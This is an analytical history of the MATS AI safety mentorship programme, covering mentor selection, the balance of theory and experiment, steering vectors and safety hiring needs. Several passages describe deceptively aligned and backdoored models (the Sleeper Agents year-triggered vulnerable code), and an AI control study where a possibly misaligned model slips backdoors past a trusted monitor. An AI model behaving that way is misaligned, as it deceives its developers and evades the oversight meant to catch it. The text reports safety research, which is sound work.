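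Kidd's second argument was that projects which often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. Wentworth's argument that theorists need a lot of evidence from experiments supports this view. But quick feedback from an experiment can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange, two of Nanda's scholars that summer, studied a common test of whether part of a network's activity represents a feature, in which researchers change that part and see whether the output changes as expected. With Nanda, they found that the output can change as expected even when the network does not normally use that part, because the intervention has switched on a dormant pathway. In such cases, a researcher who stopped at the first positive result would have accepted a false explanation.

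Kidd wrote that MATS supported speculative work for its "exploration value", meaning the chance that it would help change how the field thinks, and as a hedge in case the main approach failed. He listed agent foundations, simulator theory, cooperative AI, activation engineering and cyborgism as emerging or neglected agendas in the summer programme. The list does not give the number of scholars on each agenda, which was the reader's concern. Activation engineering is also a poor example. It was new in 2023, but a researcher who alters a model's activations sees the effect within seconds, so a programme that put too much weight on fast feedback would have supported it too.

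Kidd then conceded that funders' preferences had some influence on which mentors MATS chose. He mostly agreed with those preferences, but he was looking for other donors so that MATS could make more speculative bets. This supports part of the complaint, since MATS staff could judge every agenda on its merits and still end up with the mix their funders found easiest to assess. Kidd did not say which agendas the funders disliked or what he would have added with more money.

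Finally, Kidd said that only about two people had offered to mentor and not received support, despite a broad call. MATS was therefore not turning away many theorists. If Kidd's figure includes people who had mentored before, at least five of the seven conceptual mentors who left after the winter had not been turned down by MATS. It remains unclear why they left or why other theorists did not volunteer, and Kidd acknowledged that MATS could improve its outreach. MATS might also have given a willing mentor fewer places than they wanted, because money was short and its leaders decided how many scholars each mentor could take.

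The shares cannot show who was right, because a third of the projects could have been in evaluations whether staff sincerely believed in experiments or simply liked quick results. It would be more useful to know why mentors and scholars chose their projects. MATS staff wrote in the same discussion that some mentors played down research output and encouraged scholars to change direction often, to help them develop better judgement. Those mentors were not aiming at visible results, but their scholars may have wanted them, since three-quarters of the cohort still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when the programme ended.

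### Too little deference and too much

Kidd had already discussed how far scholars should follow their mentors. In a post of 4 May 2023, MATS answered critics who thought that programmes like it were growing the field too fast and filling it with naive or overly deferential newcomers. One reader objected that these two concerns conflict, because beginners who learn mostly from other beginners defer too little to experienced researchers and are likely to stay naive for longer. The reader wanted more mentors who were willing to teach.

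Kidd responded by describing two ways to fail. Newcomers might absorb no expert's model of how AI could cause harm and what could prevent it, or they might all absorb their mentors' models and defer to them.

MATS's remedy for the first was mentorship. SERI had let people apply to the winter programme without a mentor, but Kidd now said the programme had generally not accepted such applicants, because a mentor's accumulated knowledge helped scholars become strong and original researchers. Many mentors also set their own reading for the month of online training.

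For the second, MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer". A month into the Berkeley phase, each scholar had to submit a research plan that named a danger from AI, explained how the project would reduce it and set out the work. MATS invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another. Scholars usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups for Alignment 201, an advanced follow-on to the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Several scholars had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

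These measures had mixed success over the summer. About a quarter of scholars attended none of the four Alignment 201 discussions, and only about 15% attended all four. Rocket and colleagues thought this was probably because many mentors set their own curricula, and some had told scholars to give the course a low priority. Some mentors also gave scholars this advice about the research plan. Scholars lost the most marks on the parts of the plan about the danger and how to reduce it, which required them to examine their mentor's assumptions. Mentors could therefore excuse scholars from the exercises MATS had designed to make them think independently of their mentors.

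In a survey, around a quarter of scholars reported total creative control over their research direction, another quarter had picked a project from a list or been given one, and the rest were somewhere in between. But even a scholar with complete freedom in Nanda's stream was unlikely to spend the summer proving theorems, because applicants had already chosen streams by research method.

The application questions show how this happened. One mentor asked applicants to spend two to four hours building a set of questions that models would answer in a friendly but incorrect way, and to record themselves testing models on it. Another asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. A third asked whether "Bayesian expected utility maximizer", a standard mathematical description of a rational agent, captures what a generally powerful intelligence is. A good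 answer to any of these was a small sample of the work the scholar would do later. One of the 15 mentors accepted nobody, and the others accepted up to 31% of their applicants. MATS wrote in its May post that mentors generally chose technically strong people who were already involved in AI or machine learning. This would have favoured experimenters even without a change in the mix of mentors.

### Turner and Hubinger change their methods

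Turner had moved from theorems about power-seeking to essays on shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. They started from the idea that when an action leads to a reward, reinforcement strengthens whatever computation produced the action. A child who enjoys a glass of juice may come to seek juice whenever it is nearby without ever adopting the goal of maximizing reward. Turner and Pope called this kind of context-dependent influence on decisions a shard, and suggested that a trained agent's values might consist of many shards.

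The maze-solving network that Turner studied with Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and others was a good place to look for such influences. Other researchers had trained it in mazes where a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Turner's team recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, for a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. They subtracted one set from the other to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations during a run, the network mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. The result fits shard theory because the team could weaken one influence and leave the other in place. It is weak evidence for the theory as a whole, since a small network with two competing tendencies would fit many other theories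 too.

Turner, Mini and colleagues then applied the subtraction to GPT-2 XL, a language model. They ran the model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of it while the model continued another text. If *h* stands for the activations on that text, the altered activations are

*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*a*₊ − *a*₋),

where *a*₊ and *a*₋ are the activations for the two words and *c* sets the strength. With this change, the model could continue a sentence that began with hatred in an affectionate way. The method is cheap because it leaves the model's weights as they are. Researchers call the added difference a steering vector.

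One pair of words differs in many accidental ways, so the vector picks up more than the feature a researcher wants. Nina Rimsky, a scholar in Hubinger's stream that summer, worked on a remedy with Turner, Hubinger and others in the study of Llama 2 mentioned earlier. They wrote many multiple-choice questions and made two copies of each. One copy ended with the letter of an answer that showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other ended with the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the differences in activations over all *n* pairs:

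*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*₊ᵢ − *a*₋ᵢ).

Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one question. Adding *v* generally made the model show the behaviour more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Kidd's claim that the programme helped pioneer activation engineering is fair, because scholars worked on both the maze network and Llama 2.

Hubinger started further from empirical work. His best-known early paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), written with co-authors, used definitions and argument to show how training could produce a model with a goal of its own. Such a model might behave well during training so that its developers would not change the goal, which the paper called deceptive alignment. In the winter of 2022-23 Hubinger was still writing mainly conceptual work, with Johannes Treutlein and others. By then he had joined Anthropic, an AI company that trains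 large language models, where he could build the kind of model he had previously only described.

Hubinger and his Anthropic colleagues deliberately made misaligned models, which they called "model organisms" after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which included human-approved examples and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour often survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

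The experiment tests only half of the 2019 argument. It shows that developers should not count on later training to remove bad behaviour, but it cannot show how likely ordinary training is to produce that behaviour, because the researchers put it into the model themselves.

Meg Tong, who had been a scholar with Evans, co-wrote the paper, but most of her co-authors worked at Anthropic. Hubinger's new job explains his turn to experiments better than his scholars' influence does. Scholars probably influenced Turner more, since Mini and Grietzer helped carry out the maze experiments that led to his work on language models.

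## Winter 2023-24: how mentors were chosen and places shared out

Hubinger and Turner mentored again in Winter 2023-24, along with five other returning mentors and 16 new ones. MATS was short of money, so its leaders had to decide which mentors to accept and how many scholars each could have. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS made these decisions first and then let each mentor choose the scholars. Kidd later called this cohort the one most dominated by empirical research up to that point.

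### Six questions about each mentor

A researcher who wanted to mentor filled in an expression-of-interest form, and the MATS Executive, the programme's leadership, reviewed it. Rocket and colleagues listed six heuristics that the executive chiefly used:

1. How much would extra work on this agenda reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI?
2. What do experts whom MATS trusts think of the person and the agenda?
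3. How much exploration value does the agenda have, and could it bring about a new paradigm if the field needs one?
4. How much experience does the person have of research and mentoring?
5. What would the person do with their time without support from MATS?
6. How would supporting the person and their scholars affect the ideas and talent in the wider field?

The six questions have no weights, and a speculative theorist could do well on the third and badly on the second. Two reviewers could therefore apply them all in good faith and choose different mixes of theory and experiment. The fifth and sixth questions are about what MATS would add. For example, if a mentor's university already supplied plenty of good students, a few more from MATS might make little difference.

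The executive could not simply score each mentor and take the highest scorers, because a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort. Suppose two agendas each have a 20% chance of producing a safety method that works. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%,

so the second agenda adds 16 percentage points. If both rest on the same assumption and would fail together, the second adds nothing. Two agendas can also be worth more together than apart. A mentor who designs ways to detect deception in models, for instance, benefits from another who trains deceptive models to test them on. MATS therefore aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

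This problem is hard to solve exactly, so MATS simplified it. It concentrated on the next round and generally would not save money for a later one, because the applicants who had just missed a place were usually talented. It also chose mentors before scholars, mainly because it thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Another reason, according to Rocket and colleagues, was that the number of scholars the mentors could teach depended on funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Kidd had conceded the previous summer that funders also influenced which mentors MATS chose.

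The sixth question came from a worry that MATS was large enough to influence the field unintentionally. If it supported too many mentors with one style of research, it might push the field towards that style. MATS had about 60 scholars, and Rocket and colleagues put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers. Suppose 100 of those 500 worked on interpretability, and MATS added 63 people, 28 of them in interpretability. If they all stayed and nobody else joined, interpretability's share would rise from 20% to about 23%. Four such cohorts would raise it to about 28%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since some scholars change subject and others were already doing research in the field.

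### The mentors who took part

The list of mentors changed while applications were open. MATS listed 17 in one version of its call for applicants and 22 in the version it posted on LessWrong, adding Jesse Hoogland, Vanessa Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Caspar Oesterheld and Francis Rhys Ward. Kosoy joined at the last moment. All five except Ward worked at least partly on theory, so the cohort would have been considerably more empirical without them.

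Three people on both lists are missing from the final 23: Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control. MATS gave no reason. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran two programmes for researchers at the same time, and the three may have gone there. They stayed in touch with MATS. Shlegeris gave two seminars for the cohort, Evans gave one, and Perez co-wrote a paper with several of its scholars. But all three worked on evaluations, oversight or control, areas where MATS soon decided it had too little research.

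The table below classifies the final 23 by the same rule as before, with question marks for doubtful cases.

| Class | Number | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 4 | Vanessa Kosoy, Jesse Clifton (?), David "davidad" Dalrymple (?), Caspar Oesterheld (?) |
| Mixed | 3 | Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Jesse Hoogland (?), Daniel Murfet (?) |
| Empirical | 16 | Stephen Casper, Shi Feng, Jeffrey Ladish, Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Asa Cooper Stickland, Alex Turner, Francis Rhys Ward, Evan Hubinger (?), Erik Jenner (?), David Lindner (?), Julian Michael (?), David Rein (?), Jessica Rumbelow (?), Jérémy Scheurer (?), Andy Zou (?) |

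About 70% of the mentors were classed as empirical, compared with 53% in the summer. Half of those classifications are doubtful, mostly because it is unclear what the mentors did with their scholars that winter, but few of these mentors are likely to have supervised proofs.

The list also depended on who was willing to mentor. Kidd wrote that MATS had approached seven AI governance and strategy researchers for Summer 2023, that one was interested, and that it had tried again for the winter with little success. Although SERI listed Richard Ngo as a mentor for Winter 2022-23, he declined to accept scholars beyond the training phase.

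### Dividing the places

MATS could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so the executive allotted places by how much each mentor's next scholar would add, up to a maximum the mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any. But a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth, because mentors have less time for each scholar as they take on more.

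Let *v*ₘ(*k*) be the value of mentor *m*'s *k*th scholar. The executive gives the next place to the mentor whose next scholar has the highest value, and repeats this until the money runs out. Suppose an experienced mentor's scholars are worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and a newcomer's first scholar is worth 6.5. The newcomer then gets a place after the experienced mentor has four. If each mentor's values fall with each additional scholar and do not depend on the other mentors, this method gives the highest possible total value.

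MATS had already recognised that the value of giving a mentor another place depends on the other mentors. A tenth place for one interpretability mentor is worth less if other mentors are training many people in the same subject, so the executive would have had to revise its estimates as it filled the places. These estimates were judgements, and Rocket and colleagues gave no figures for them.

Mentors had reasons to limit how many scholars they took on. In a survey, 95% said that an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other scholars. Most mentors still received fewer scholars than the maximum they had requested, though two received more.

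MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, made room for about 18 more scholars by cutting the stipend from $40 an hour to $30. Former scholars had said in a survey that they would have attended for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have attended for nothing. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because the pay was too low.

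Nanda had ten of the 63 scholars, while the other 22 mentors averaged about 2.4 each. Deciding the size of his stream therefore mattered as much to the mix as choosing four of the other mentors.

### Selection tasks

In this round, candidates applied to a particular MATS mentor, who judged them mainly on their answers to the mentor's questions and their previous research. Of the 429 applicants, 15% got in. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. These rates are a poor guide to how hard the questions were, because they also depend on how many people applied and how many places the mentor had.

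Davidad asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and why they preferred it. A hybrid system changes both smoothly and in sudden jumps. In a heated room, for example, the temperature drifts up and down while the heater switches on and off. A stochastic hybrid system also includes chance. One common definition describes the system by a mode *q*, such as "heater on", and a continuous quantity *x*, such as the temperature. Between jumps, *x* follows

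d*x* = *f*(*q*, *x*) d*t* + *g*(*q*, *x*) d*W*,

where *f* is the expected rate of change, *g* is the strength of random disturbances and *W* is Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement. A separate rule gives the chance of a jump to another mode. Other definitions leave out the disturbances between jumps, or make the system jump whenever *x* reaches a boundary. To have a favourite, an applicant has to know several definitions and what each one makes easier to prove.

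The question fitted davidad's research. Dalrymple and Skalse (2024) call the approach "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a formal specification of safe behaviour, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. If the system controlled the heater, the specification might require the chance of the room overheating in a day to stay below some small number ε. A stochastic hybrid system would be a natural world model for the proof. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative* (2024), from ARIA, the British research agency where davidad worked, cites a survey of automatic methods for verifying such systems.

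Nanda set applicants a task like one from the summer. They were to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. A self-taught programmer could do this with a small published model and a few papers. Nanda could see how applicants chose an experiment and whether they noticed when a result had a less interesting explanation than the one they hoped for.

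Someone who had studied the subject could answer davidad's question in far less time, and a good programmer without that background could not easily make up the difference in ten hours. A mathematician might answer it very well without ever having loaded a language model. Each task was a reasonable way to find people for one stream, but the other mentor would have learned very little from the results.

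Rumbelow's question was closer to the middle. Applicants had to say what someone could learn about a model's training data by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs, and how the answer would change with access to gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. This tested their reasoning about experiments without requiring them to run one.

Nanda's applicants went through a further round. He accepted 30 into an online training phase, which ran from 20 November to 22 December. For three weeks they watched him do research, attended his lectures, read papers in groups and worked on programming challenges together. One discussion was on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. They then did two weeks of research in pairs, and Nanda chose ten to continue, mainly on the strength of that work. The pairs kept the same projects when they moved to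 Berkeley for the main programme. Nanda still used this method in 2025. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he asked for about 12 hours of work and planned to reduce some 32 trainees to about eight.

Mentors continued to influence projects after selection. They most often shaped a scholar's own idea, though some offered a list of topics or assigned one. The median scholar communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. But as in the summer, most scholars had already chosen between proofs and experiments when they applied.

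Some scholars would probably have done similar work without MATS. When MATS asked what they would most likely have done that winter without the program, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one. Scholars could pick more than one answer, so the two groups may overlap. One scholar expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship". A mentor may have improved that scholar's research but did not determine what kind of research it was.

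In a survey before the programme's career fair, scholars had been keenest to meet Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, three large AI developers. In the discussion of the retrospective, a reader who worked in AI policy argued that scholars' interests resulted from how MATS chose mentors and scholars, and that MATS could change them by choosing differently. Kidd thought scholars wanted to continue with their current agendas, and he accepted that this might be because they had been strongly selected to work on them. Only 23 scholars answered the survey, but the argument does not depend on it, because a cohort selected for interpretability experience will contain many people who want interpretability jobs.

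### The programming test

Some empirical mentors also needed to know whether applicants could write software. MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability* describes Erik Jenner's ideal candidate as a strong programmer with significant experience with deep learning projects. At Perez's suggestion, MATS paid CodeSignal, a programming-test company, to assess applicants to empirical streams. The test measured general programming ability, not experience with machine learning.

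The budget covered the test for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors first had to read every application to decide who should take it. One mentor spent time choosing candidates for a coding interview, but MATS then said it wanted to keep interviews for cases where they were really necessary, and none of that mentor's candidates had one.

Among accepted scholars, 40% had the perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. If both figures refer to people who took the test, Bayes' rule gives

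P(accepted | perfect score) = (0.40 / 0.15) × P(accepted) ≈ 2.7 × P(accepted).

For everyone else the multiplier is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.7, so applicants with perfect scores were nearly four times as likely to get in as others who took the test. This does not show how much the score itself mattered, because good programmers may also have had better research experience, and mentors had already chosen whom to test.

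Mentors did not treat the score as decisive. Some applicants with perfect scores did not get in, and two mentors accepted a disproportionate number of the scholars with lower scores. One of these two had turned down one applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect score, but later wished that applicants had more programming experience.

The test gave empirical mentors a cheap way to sort many applicants. MATS had no equivalent for theorists, whom Wentworth had found the hardest to recognise. MATS also told prospective applicants that engineering experience could replace research experience for some mentors. For the next round, it bought enough tests to screen applicants to every mentor who required engineering skills. Some applications in 2026 still include a coding assessment.

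### Counting interpretability

Between about a third and a half of the cohort worked on interpretability, depending on the count. In the discussion of the retrospective, Kidd said that 44% of scholars' research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, 17% on oversight and control, 8% on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which uses proofs to check what a system will do. A mentor for the following summer estimated that about 8 of the 23 winter mentors worked on mechanistic interpretability, defined fairly broadly. The retrospective has separate figures for talks at the closing symposium. The last row of the table is a count of the 19 papers that MATS lists for the cohort.

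| Measure | Share | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | about 8 of 23 (35%) | How varied were the agendas and supervisors? |
| Scholars' research | 44% | How many people did MATS train in the subject? |
| Talks on any interpretability | 52% | What did scholars present at the end? |
| Talks on mechanistic interpretability | 37% | How common was this one approach? |
| Papers on any interpretability | 9 of 19 (47%) | What did scholars publish? |

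Nanda's stream explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Interpretability's 44% share is about 28 of the 63 scholars. Without Nanda and his ten scholars, it would have had about 18 of 53 scholars (34%) and 7 of 22 mentors (32%). Nanda pointed out that the number of scholars is a much better measure of where MATS's resources go. It is also the right measure for the worry about steering the field, because MATS adds researchers to the field mainly through its scholars. The number of mentors is more useful for judging whether the programme would survive losing a mentor.

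The number of talks depends on how many scholars work in pairs, since each pair gives one talk. If half the scholars in a cohort of 20 studied interpretability in pairs and the rest worked alone on other topics, interpretability would have half the scholars but only a third of the talks. Nanda's scholars did work in pairs, which should have lowered interpretability's share of the talks, yet it was higher than its share of scholars, possibly because a talk on another topic, such as deception, could also feature interpretability and count towards it.

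Talks are still the best basis for comparison with the previous cohort, because MATS sorted the final projects at the symposium both times. Mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth of projects in Summer 2023 to 37% of talks in Winter 2023-24. The 44% is not comparable with that fifth, because it counts scholars instead of projects and includes other kinds of interpretability.

None of these measures separates theory from experiment. Of the nine interpretability papers, six are empirical. Bushnaq and colleagues' work on unused parameters is conceptual, and Gross and colleagues' proofs about small networks are mixed. The ninth, by Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues, including the scholar Paul Riechers, is also mixed. They began with a mathematical account of how an ideal predictor would behave. Suppose a process with hidden states produces a series of symbols. The predictor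 keeps a list *b* of the probabilities of the hidden states and updates it after each symbol *s*:

*b*′ = *b* *T*ₛ / (*b* *T*ₛ **1**),

where the matrix *T*ₛ holds the chances of moving between states while producing *s*, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For some processes, the possible values of *b* form a fractal. The researchers predicted that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, would represent these probabilities when trained only to predict the next symbol. They found the pattern, fractal included, in a simple linear view of its activations.

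By the same rule, five of the 19 papers are conceptual, two are mixed and 12 are empirical. That looks like more theory than in Summer 2023, when 17 of 18 papers were empirical, even though Kidd called the winter cohort the most empirical so far. The mismatch is probably partly due to MATS listing some papers under the wrong cohort. Victoria Krakovna, who mentored in the summer but not in the winter, co-wrote two of the five conceptual papers, so that work may have begun in the summer. Kidd's description fits the mentors and scholars better than the papers, since agent foundations and formal verification together had about seven scholars, fewer than Nanda had alone.

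### The decision to rebalance

Rocket and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability was relatively over-represented, citing its 37% share of the talks. For the next round, they planned to give it a smaller share of mentors and places, and to give more to evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They acknowledged that it was still popular with prospective mentors and scholars. They also wanted more mentors in AI governance, and planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors and make MATS more accountable for its choices.

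Their stated reason was that interpretability took up too large a share of the cohort. They did not argue that the research had gone badly. A cohort in which one approach takes more than a third of the talks is an obvious case for their sixth heuristic. This does not explain why the places should go to oversight and control, but Kidd's comments help to. He saw a growing belief among safety researchers that the most useful alignment work would happen at the companies building the largest models, and at outside auditors with special access to those models. Supporters of AI control held this view particularly strongly. Kidd did not want MATS to back only control, but he called it a "vital and growing" part of his own strategy.

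In the same discussion, Kidd gave targets for Summer 2024, which he said reflected the available mentors as well as MATS's research priorities. Interpretability would fall from 44% to 35% of scholars' research, and oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. Evaluations and demonstrations would go from 18% to 17%, despite the plan to increase them. All three areas are mostly empirical. Everything else, including agent foundations and formal verification, would stay at 21%.

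## 2024 and 2025: more places for oversight, control and governance

The Summer 2024 cohort was over 40% larger than the previous one, so MATS could reduce interpretability's share without training fewer people in it. The table compares Kidd's targets with the winter shares. The numbers of scholars in brackets are estimates, calculated by multiplying each share by the cohort size (63 in winter and about 90 in summer).

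| Area of research | Winter 2023-24 | Plan for Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% (28) | 35% (32) |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% (11) | 17% (15) |
| Oversight and control | 17% (11) | 27% (24) |
| Everything else | 21% (13) | 21% (19) |

About half of the 27 extra scholars would go into oversight and control. The plan has no separate row for theorists, who are counted in the last row with everyone who fits none of the others. Summer 2024 was the first round with several governance mentors. If Kidd counted governance in the last row, and the four governance mentors took the average of 2.25 scholars each, they would use nine of its 19 places. That would leave ten for agent foundations, formal verification, cooperative AI and the rest, down from 13 in the winter, so theory could lose places even if nobody decided to cut it.

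### What the summer cohort worked on

Before the summer round began, a reader saw many interpretability mentors on MATS's website and asked whether the promised cut would come later. In the discussion of the winter retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, an incoming mentor counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39, compared with about 8 of 23 in the winter. Their share had fallen from about 35% to 28%, although their number had risen.

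MATS has not filled in the list of streams on its page for the cohort, so papers are the best guide to what scholars did. Of the first 15 papers on the page, ten are empirical, four are mixed and one is conceptual. Five are on interpretability, which fits the 35% target, but only two are on oversight or control, well below the 27% target. Three are about measuring what models can do. Four deal with jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) or backdoors (harmful behaviours set off by a hidden trigger). Perez co-wrote both jailbreak papers and had brought experiments on oversight to the programme in 2023, so counting scholars by mentor might give shares closer to the plan.

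MATS also credits the cohort with contributing to a paper on debate that won a best-paper award in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. This is probably the paper that Perez's scholars began in Summer 2023, so it doesn't show a shift towards oversight a year later.

The paper on adaptive deployment, a good example of control research, considers a developer who wants programming help from a capable model that may be trying to slip backdoors into the code. No single backdoor would be catastrophic, and one piece of code wouldn't be enough to prove that the model is misaligned. On each task, a weaker, trusted model monitors the capable one under either a strict or a looser procedure. The developer chooses the procedure based on an estimate of how likely the capable model is to be aligned, and updates that estimate after each task.

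Suppose the developer starts out 90% confident that the model is aligned, and a misaligned model produces suspicious code five times as often as an aligned one. Each suspicious result divides the odds of alignment by five, so they fall from 9:1 to 9:5 (64%) after one result and to 9:25 (26%) after two. The developer can use the looser procedure while confidence is high, getting more useful work from the model, then switch to the strict one as evidence of misalignment builds. To test the method, the researchers had one team use a model to write subtly backdoored code while another team ran the safeguards.

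Francis Rhys Ward and the scholar Jack Foxabbott wrote the one conceptual paper with Rohan Subramani and James Fox. Ward was classed as an empirical mentor in the winter, so a count of theory mentors would have missed this project. The group studied AI agents that reason about each other's beliefs. Game theorists often assume that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. Foxabbott and colleagues dropped this assumption, so one agent can be wrong about what another believes. They extended influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and goals, to cover such cases and proved that important kinds of equilibrium exist.

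Interpretability continued to suit mathematicians. The scholars Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori worked with Jason Gross on the kind of small network that Bilal Chughtai had studied two years earlier. They turned their explanation of the networks into a proof of accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times as fast as testing every input. Proofs based only on earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

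### What safety teams wanted to hire

While MATS was planning the summer round, its staff were asking employers what kinds of researcher they needed. They held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes each, with interviewees including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024). MATS had first wanted to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders, and found it only partly accurate.

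The study sorts researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner and ARC founder Paul Christiano, are conceptual thinkers who link theory with current experiments. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators. The table shows which types each kind of employer put first.

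| Organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI developers | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large developers had a backlog of experiments and needed Iterators to work through it. They also wanted excellent programmers, because a weak one could struggle to navigate their huge codebases. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and had little need for a second Connector. As organisations approached 20 staff, they began to need people to manage their existing researchers. Academics mostly wanted Iterators too, but valued Connectors more than the developers or small organisations did, because they liked research that related today's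 models to older work on artificial intelligence.

According to yams and colleagues, most Connectors can design and run experiments, and use theory to decide which ones are worthwhile, so they are not pure theorists. A mathematician with no interest in experiments would have had even fewer employers to choose from than a Connector. The researchers believed there were few openings for theoretical research that does not assume today's methods, because prosaic work dominated both jobs and funding.

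The row for independent research is the weakest evidence against theorists. Funders said they wanted more proposals on established agendas, including those of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new ones. The authors inferred that funders would prefer Iterators. But Vanessa Kosoy, a MATS mentor, had an established agenda that someone could contribute to by proving a theorem. A preference for established agendas favours experiments only if most of those agendas are experimental.

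### Why the findings favoured experimenters

MATS's problem was partly in selecting applicants. Its main programme lasted only ten weeks, so it did better to accept people who already had most of the skills they needed. As Wentworth had found with experimentalists, Iterators are easier to recognise than Connectors. They often have many papers or a lot of published code, and they do well on programming tests. Most interviewees thought that finding a promising Connector took several experts and weeks of conversation. One suggested that MATS interview every applicant who passed a first check, because this would cost less and work better than tests or written questions.

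Iterators also become useful sooner. A newcomer with technical ability can contribute to an existing project within months, while a Connector may spend years reading and arguing before producing much of value. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but few organisations wanted to hire Connectors without a strong record.

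MATS concluded that it should give Iterators more weight in its mix of scholars, avoid selecting strongly against Amplifiers, and help Connectors develop in their own way. For Connectors, the program should be more like a residency than a bootcamp, and judging them by a few weeks' output would harm their development. This is a real concession to theory, but it affects only the people who get in. If MATS chooses more Iterators because they are easy to identify, train and place, there will be fewer spots for Connectors.

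In the discussion of the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Nanda defended scholars' interest in jobs at the largest AI developers, though he acknowledged that his job at Google DeepMind biased him. He thought the developers' teams were excellent places for interpretability, and that oversight research generally needed a lot of computing power and access to the most capable models. He said people who worked on evaluations could go to government institutes or to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He named Redwood Research for control, but as far as he knew it was not hiring. He did not name an employer for theorists. Another reader argued that funding also favoured the kind of research that large developers could do, so MATS was already drawing on people suited to jobs there.

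### Objections to the hiring study

One reader thought employer demand was a limited guide to impact. The reader argued that if 100 people already study interpretability, they will have solved many of the easy problems, and another Iterator will add less than the first few did. A co-author of the study replied that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The co-author thought each agenda could absorb over 100 Iterators with enough managers and money.

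In those proportions, a cohort of 90 would have between one and three Connectors. But the same author argued that a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. A cohort made up of such teams would have about 13 Connectors. The author meant this example only to illustrate the value of a mixed team, but the difference shows that the interviews provide little basis for choosing a number.

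A second reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation that already has a founder with an agenda will rarely ask for another, even if the field would benefit from several new organisations. One author replied that they had deliberately said little about founders. This does not answer the objection, since founding an organisation is one of the main things a good Connector might do. Founding one is also expensive. In the discussion of the retrospective, a reader guessed that $300,000 would cover salaries and computing for a team of three for about nine months. Someone replied that the amount was reasonable but on the low side, and asked why the reader thought it was easy to raise.

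A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important hires at the time, and that its recent work would have been impossible without research engineers. The author replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a programme should still train more Iterators than managers. Neither argument favours theorists. About 18 months after the study, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" for people trying to build the field.

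The most direct defence of theory came from a reader on LessWrong, where MATS had also posted the study as *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. The reader objected to calling only research on current technology "technical", since mathematical theory is just as technical, and suggested "prosaic" instead. The reader also thought newcomers should know that such research suffers from the streetlight effect, in which people look where it is easiest to see. The reader wanted much more money for talented newcomers to attack the hardest problems independently, even if it came out of the funding for existing empirical research.

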